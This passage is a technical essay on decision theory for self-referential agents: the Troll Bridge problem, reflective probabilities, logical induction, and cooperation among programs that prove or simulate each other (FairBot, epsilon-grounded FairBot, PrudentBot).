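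In the version above, the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a mathematical fact that is the same for everyone. This makes the problem hard to dismiss as a trick aimed at one kind of agent. It may seem unfair because, in Demski's telling, the troll punishes agents that cross "for a dumb reason", but the troll in the version above never examines the agent's reasons.

One reader of the post suggested that the result depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that whether an agent acts sensibly shouldn't depend on its default, and that the problem could use a troll that also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. That troll examines the agent's reasons, so it is easier to call unfair.

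The most natural change of default, however, doesn't require a new troll. An agent that crosses unless PA proves that crossing yields −10 has the rule c ↔ ¬□(c → □⊥), whose solution is ⊥. PA proves that this agent never crosses, so it follows trivially that crossing would yield −10, as in the five-and-ten problem. If we add the rule that the agent crosses when PA proves it won't, the solution becomes □⊥, as before.

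### What "if I cross" means

The remaining possible fault is in how the agent interprets "if I cross". Demski credits all the results in his post to Sam Eisenstat, whose *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* had presented the same structure without the troll, using payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. Eisenstat locates the fault in line 1 above, which goes from the action to the proof that must have led to it. The proof search causes the crossing, so this step reasons from an effect back to its cause. The logic is valid, but it isn't what we usually mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed.

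For ordinary causes, the standard way to avoid this is to draw a diagram of causes and effects, then cut the arrows leading into the action and keep those leading out of it. Supposing a different action then changes only the action's effects. Eisenstat wrote that logic did not yet have a good counterpart to this method. We can't cut the link between a program's code and its output, because the output is a mathematical consequence of the code.

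Demski compares the agent with someone who follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. In the Smoking Lesion puzzle, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. On the usual analysis, someone who follows evidential decision theory would not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of the agent's own theory corresponds to the lesion.

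Not everyone thinks the agent reasons badly. One commenter put its argument roughly this way: "If I cross, I must have proved that it's a good idea, so I must have proved that my theory is consistent. Then it is inconsistent, and the bridge collapses." Demski agreed that this describes the argument and that it isn't obviously pathological, but he didn't find it obviously sane either.

Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she plays something else. The commenter replied that this reasoning can be sensible, for instance if a player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were bad. Demski agreed, but still thought it a mistake to count a move as evidence of poor play if the move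 would fail only because of that same poor play.

Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example without a troll or a proof. An agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then be insane and probably come to harm in other ways. So it expects the right path to turn out badly and keeps going left. If this is the only reason it goes left, something has gone wrong, because it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

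Scott Garrabrant hoped to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. He conjectured that if "crossing leads to collapse" has a short proof and "crossing leads to safety" has only much longer ones, then the bridge really would collapse. Eisenstat's post refutes this with an agent that searches only proofs of up to n characters, for which the less plausible answer has the shorter proof. The length of the Löbian proof that crossing is bad grows only logarithmically with n. PA also proves that crossing pays +10, by a proof that simply runs the agent and shows that it doesn't cross, but this proof must be longer than n characters or the agent would have found it and crossed.

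*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a modified conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* later incorporated proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. The variant gives definite answers about impossible situations, but those answers aren't necessarily a good basis for decisions.

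### Agents that weigh the risk

Demski argues that an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs may also refuse to cross, and that its refusal, unlike the proof-based agent's, is clearly a mistake. One might expect this agent to cross because PA is almost certainly consistent, so a small chance of losing 10 seems worth taking for a large chance of gaining 10.

His agent assigns probability 0 to every sentence that its theory refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability of not crossing is 0, it takes the stream. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and takes the stream if the payoffs are equal. The first two clauses are the same repair as before, and are useful here because calculating the expected payoff of an action with probability 0 involves dividing 0 by 0. The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent crosses *because*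 its probability of crossing was 0.

Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent is then certain of this, so crossing has a lower expected payoff than taking the stream. The agent could therefore cross only because it had assigned probability 0 to crossing, in which case the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent takes the stream.

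The size of the loss makes no difference. Even if a collapse meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, the agent would give up a gain of 10 to avoid it, because it treats the collapse as certain and never weighs it against the chance of success.

Several readers objected that real agents don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. One pointed out that such an agent can cross without a proof if it has a rule of thumb that the bridge is 99 per cent likely to hold. Demski answered that the rule of thumb lasts only until the agent finds the Löbian proof, which removes its uncertainty. Another reader doubted that Löb's theorem applies to what an agent with limited time can discover. Demski referred him to Critch's bounded theorem but admitted that it requires further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof. His claim is therefore less secure for these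 agents than for agents that know every consequence of their beliefs.

A third suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, but it is hard to know when to stop. Thinking more usually helps, an agent's early conclusions tend to be unreliable, and this proof is short enough that the agent may find it before it has considered stopping. If the agent recognises the danger only by working through the proof, it has already reached the proof it was supposed to avoid.

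Crossing at random now and then to see whether the bridge holds does not block the Löbian argument if the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore, as in Demski's version. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use logical induction, and Demski draws the same parallel. He claims that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof and never crosses again. He does not give the proof for this case.

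This version is less convincing as a criticism of the agent, because the troll now destroys the bridge exactly when the agent could learn something. Demski answers that an agent that learns only from experience can still get across if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good. The agent that reasons logically becomes certain that crossing is bad, whatever it believed at first.

Demski and Garrabrant also worry that exploration, in which an agent tries an action at random, may not show what would happen if the agent took that action deliberately. A security guard whose employer can read his code might get away with a single random theft, because the employer can't predict it. If he concluded that stealing is worthwhile and adopted it as a policy, the employer would see this in his code and not hire him.

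Demski calls the situation a catch-22, because agents without the chicken rule fall for spurious proofs and agents with it refuse to cross the bridge. In the discussion of his post, he favoured letting an agent learn the consequences of its actions from the occasions on which it takes them, even where those expectations conflict with what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. After crossing many similar bridges, the agent could then expect to cross this one safely. A reader replied that this agent would be crossing despite a proof that crossing yields −10, which the troll could count as a dumb reason. Demski answered that such a troll punishes any agent whose expectations differ from what is provable, which assumes from the start that staying off the bridge is the right decision.

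## Probabilities and simulation in place of proof

The agents so far have mostly relied on each other only after finding a proof, which either settles a question completely or isn't found. An agent could instead estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate, or run the opponent's program to see what it does. Estimating leads back to self-reference, because an agent that considers another agent's estimates soon needs probabilities for statements about its own estimates. Simulating avoids most of the logic if the chain of simulations ends.

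### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found that an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences can come close to the definition of truth that Tarski's theorem rules out. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

The agent assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ. These probabilities are coherent, which means that tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The language has a symbol for P, so the agent also assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

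Ideally the agent would know these exactly, but a probabilistic version of the liar paradox prevents this. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would know that, so it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 1, the agent would know that too, and would be certain that G is false. The four researchers therefore asked for slightly less, in a *reflection principle* for all rational numbers a and b:

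> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent now knows its probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. The first half of the liar argument still shows that P(G) = 1, but the second half fails because the principle makes the agent certain only that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. The agent can consistently believe that P(G) is below 1 by less than any positive rational number. A sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a probability below 0.5" can only have probability 0.5, and the agent is evenly divided over whether its own probability for that sentence is just below 0.5.

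In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky credits Christiano with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to show that such probabilities exist. The proof does not give a method for calculating them, and no program can calculate them.

The errors are small, but they leave the agent certain of a false sentence. G amounts to "there is a number n for which P(G) < 1 − 1/n", which is false because P(G) is 1. The agent is certain that such an n exists, yet for each particular n it is also certain that n is not such a number. Similarly, the agents in the procrastination paradox are sure that somebody will press the button, although nobody does.

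The agent also cannot accept its own reflection principle. It is certain of G, which is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", so it is certain that P(G) < 1. Applied to G, the principle would then imply that "P(G) < 1" has probability 1. But if the agent is certain that its probabilities are coherent, it is also certain that "P(G) < 1" has the same probability as G, and so a probability below 1. It therefore believes that the principle fails for G, although the principle is true.

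Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead states such principles with a truth predicate. Roughly, if it is *true* that φ has a given probability, the agent is certain that it does.

Losing Löb's theorem is more serious for agents that model each other. Suppose two agents share the same probabilities, and each cooperates if the other's cooperation has a probability above 0.9. If that probability is 1, both cooperate, and if it is 0, both defect, so either estimate turns out to be right. The reflection principle permits both. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to settle such self-confirming sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. Without such a version, nothing rules out two FairBots both defecting because each expects the other to defect.

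### Payor's lemma with a threshold

Payor's lemma needs less than Löb's theorem, so Demski looked for a probabilistic version of it. Let □ₚx mean that P(x) > p, for some threshold p below 1. The lemma then states:

> If ⊢ □ₚ(□ₚx → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

It assumes two rules:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ x, then ⊢ □ₚx.
- Weak distributivity: if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ □ₚx → □ₚy.

Ordinary distributivity fails for probabilities. If x and x → y each have probability 0.92, the probability of y may be only 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.9 the first two pass and y does not. The weak rule, which requires a proof of x → y, is enough for Payor's six-line proof, because that proof uses distributivity only once, on a tautology.

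Yudhister Kumar applied the lemma to groups in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma*. Let E be "everyone cooperates" and let e be the highest threshold in the group. Each agent cooperates if the probability of □ₑE → E exceeds its own threshold. If that probability exceeds e, it exceeds every agent's threshold, so the group meets the lemma's assumption and E is provable. This inference works only if the agents share the same probabilities, but Kumar gives each agent its own, so one agent's probability could exceed e while another's does not.

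To justify the two rules, Kumar used the 2013 logic and assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski objected that this is false, because the liar sentence G has probability 1 but is neither provable nor true. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

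One can repair the argument by asking what the agents are certain of instead of what is provable. Suppose they share probabilities that satisfy the reflection principle, and are certain of each other's rules and of the coherence of those probabilities. Because they are certain of coherence, they are certain that □ₑE → E is at least as probable as E. So they are certain that if E passes the threshold e, then □ₑE → E passes it too and, by their rules, everyone cooperates. This means they are certain of □ₑE → E. Its probability is therefore 1, which is above every threshold, so all the agents cooperate.

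These agents also cooperate with DefectBot. An agent that is certain DefectBot will defect assigns E a probability of 0, and by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below e. It is therefore certain that □ₑE is false, which makes it certain of □ₑE → E, and so it cooperates. Critch's agents had the same weakness with a Rosser predicate. This behavior conflicts with Kumar's description of his rule as a version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors", since the agent cooperates because it is sure there is a defector.

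One commenter considered agents that only probably cooperate when their conditions hold. If each of three agents does so with probability above two thirds, a similar argument proves that E has positive probability. Demski pointed out that this result is more loosely connected to what the agents do, since it matters only if their probabilities are accurate.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

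The 2013 probabilities are not computable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes probabilities that a program can compute and improve over time. It treats each sentence as a stock whose shares are worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for φ on day n is the price Pₙ(φ) at which it will buy or sell a share of φ.

Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems, and by day n it might have listed everything that PA can prove in at most n characters. Traders place orders based on the prices, using strategies computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings and losses count as possible if they occur under some assignment of truth values that the listed theorems have not yet ruled out. Prices that no such trader exploits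 form a *logical inductor*.

Many properties follow from this condition. If φ costs 50 cents and ¬φ costs 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and is guaranteed to get $1, without knowing what φ means. A trader that could do this repeatedly would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor such gaps must shrink to zero.

The liar paradox can also prevent a market from having a stable price. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with the price, which ensures that a stable price exists. As n grows, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be below 80 cents.

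A logical inductor over PA also assigns high probability to PA's consistency when proof length is bounded. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for ZF, if ZF is consistent. But its probability for "PA is consistent", with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because no theorem of PA rules out the non-standard numbers that might code a contradiction.

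This kind of learning could help with the proof-length problem that left PrudentBot's matches undecided. A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the theorems in any easily generated sequence, even when their proofs are very long. So by day k it would assign a probability near 1 to FairBotₖ defecting against DefectBot, although a proof might not be available until much later.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust, which in rough terms is

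> P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 0.95, it already gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95 under that supposition. A sharp cut-off would make this false for some sentences. Let φ be "my later probability for φ is below 0.5". If the agent supposes that its later probability is 0.5 or more, then φ is false under that supposition. The precise theorem therefore uses a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above the threshold. The agent can then trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to be wrong about sentences like this one.

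A parent needs something similar from its successor, but the theorem covers only an agent's own later prices, not another agent's, even if that agent also satisfies the criterion. The guarantees also concern long sequences of sentences. A logical inductor is still one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so the criterion guarantees nothing about one opponent on a particular day, which is what an agent faces in a game played once.

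Levine suggests that an agent with no proof yet use the price of "the opponent cooperates" as its degree of confidence in the opponent. This works best when the opponent's move does not depend on that price. If two agents use the same prices and each cooperates when the other's cooperation is priced above 90 cents, a high price makes both cooperate and a low price makes both defect. No trader can profit by betting against either pattern.

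The criterion also does not determine what would happen if an agent took an action it will not take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians could answer sensibly in 1993, but once the theorem was proved, anything could be derived from its negation. An inductor may give reasonable answers to such questions before the proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues found no guarantee that it does. An agent in the five-and-ten problem needs this kind of answer about the bill it does not take.

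### Sometimes cooperating without looking

Oesterheld proposed ε-grounded FairBot in 2019 to end the regress between programs that simulate each other. It has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

When two copies play, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates without simulating anything. Every earlier run copies that move, so both players cooperate. A chain has 1/ε runs on average, including the original. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) set ε at 0.01, which gives an average of 100 runs, 99 of them simulations. At that setting, fewer than one chain in a hundred is longer than 500 runs.

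The drawback of this method is that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With Howard's payoffs and ε = 0.01, it gets 0.99 on average and DefectBot gets 1.02. But the player who submitted DefectBot would have got 2 by submitting ε-grounded FairBot instead. In general DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε, so two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, the limit is 2/3. An opponent cannot gain by cooperating only in simulations, because its program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

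Time limits can break this cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. The program would otherwise cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, but a long chain of simulations can exceed the limit and make it defect. The author tried to avoid nested simulation by running the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperating if the opponent didn't exploit CooperateBot. However, an opponent can recognise this test and cooperate only with programs that ignore their input.

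### Three or more players

With two opponents to simulate, each run starts 2(1 − ε) others on average, so the runs multiply. If ε is 0.01 and every run draws its own random number, the process halts with probability 1/99. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent makes the process halt and is good enough for some games, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game where this approach fails.

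In their game, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the others and give it to the other. If everybody cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it. Player 2 gets less than 6 only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also defects, which leaves it with 5. So the threat that deters player 2 from defecting includes a defection by player 3. A player 1 that simulates only player 3 and sees it defect cannot tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2, so it does not know whom to punish.

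Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it makes an opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so that every simulated program has a lower count. It then responds to the whole series of moves it has seen.

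In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds will follow, so keeping its reputation can always benefit it. The simulations end because the counts keep falling, but with three players and a count of 10, a program that does not store earlier results needs more than a million runs.

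With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any average payoffs the players could produce together, if each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Some of these outcomes require the players to coordinate their randomising, and Tennenholtz's theorem about text comparison does not cover those.

Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can reach every equilibrium that text comparison can. A version that uses private random numbers still reaches more equilibria than Oesterheld's original programs, even with two players. It also handles the game above, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the three moves. Which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach without shared random numbers is an open question.

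### A simulator against a prover

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld asks whether agents that simulate and agents that prove can cooperate with each other. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates", and let G be the statement "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, whatever random number it draws".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □G → F | FairBot's definition |
| 2 | F → G | ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot |
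| 3 | □G → G | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G | Löb's theorem |
| 5 | F | Necessitation from line 4, then line 1 |

They do cooperate, because for FairBot, playing against ε-grounded FairBot is much like playing against a copy of itself. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Line 2 is already such a proof, so CIMCIC does not need Löb's theorem here.

The random draw adds little difficulty. Oesterheld treats it as an extra input, a string of random bits. If ε is 1/128, the program cooperates at once when the first seven bits are all 0, and a proof in PA can handle that case and the remaining cases separately.

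ε-grounded FairBot fails PrudentBot's second test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects, and ε-grounded FairBot usually does too. Oesterheld fixes this by requiring only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 0.01, PrudentBot cooperates when θ is 0.99 but not when it is 0.995.

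A simulator does not need a sound theory. A FairBot using PA + □⊥ can be exploited by a program that searches endlessly for a contradiction. Against that program, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs forever, which counts as defecting. If PA itself were inconsistent, ε-grounded FairBot would lose no more to DefectBot than if PA were consistent.

The simulator instead needs an opponent that behaves the same way in the simulation as in the game. A program that can check a clock or contact an outside server might not. If the opponent does behave the same way, the simulator can deal with it even when it is very hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks, which can still be run although it may be impossible to prove anything about their output.

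However, a simulation shows the outcome of only the match it runs, which is a serious limitation when an agent has to approve a successor. In the chocolate problem, running a proposed successor would show whether it takes the chocolate, but infinitely many programs might later ask it for approval, and no finite number of runs could check its answer to all of them.
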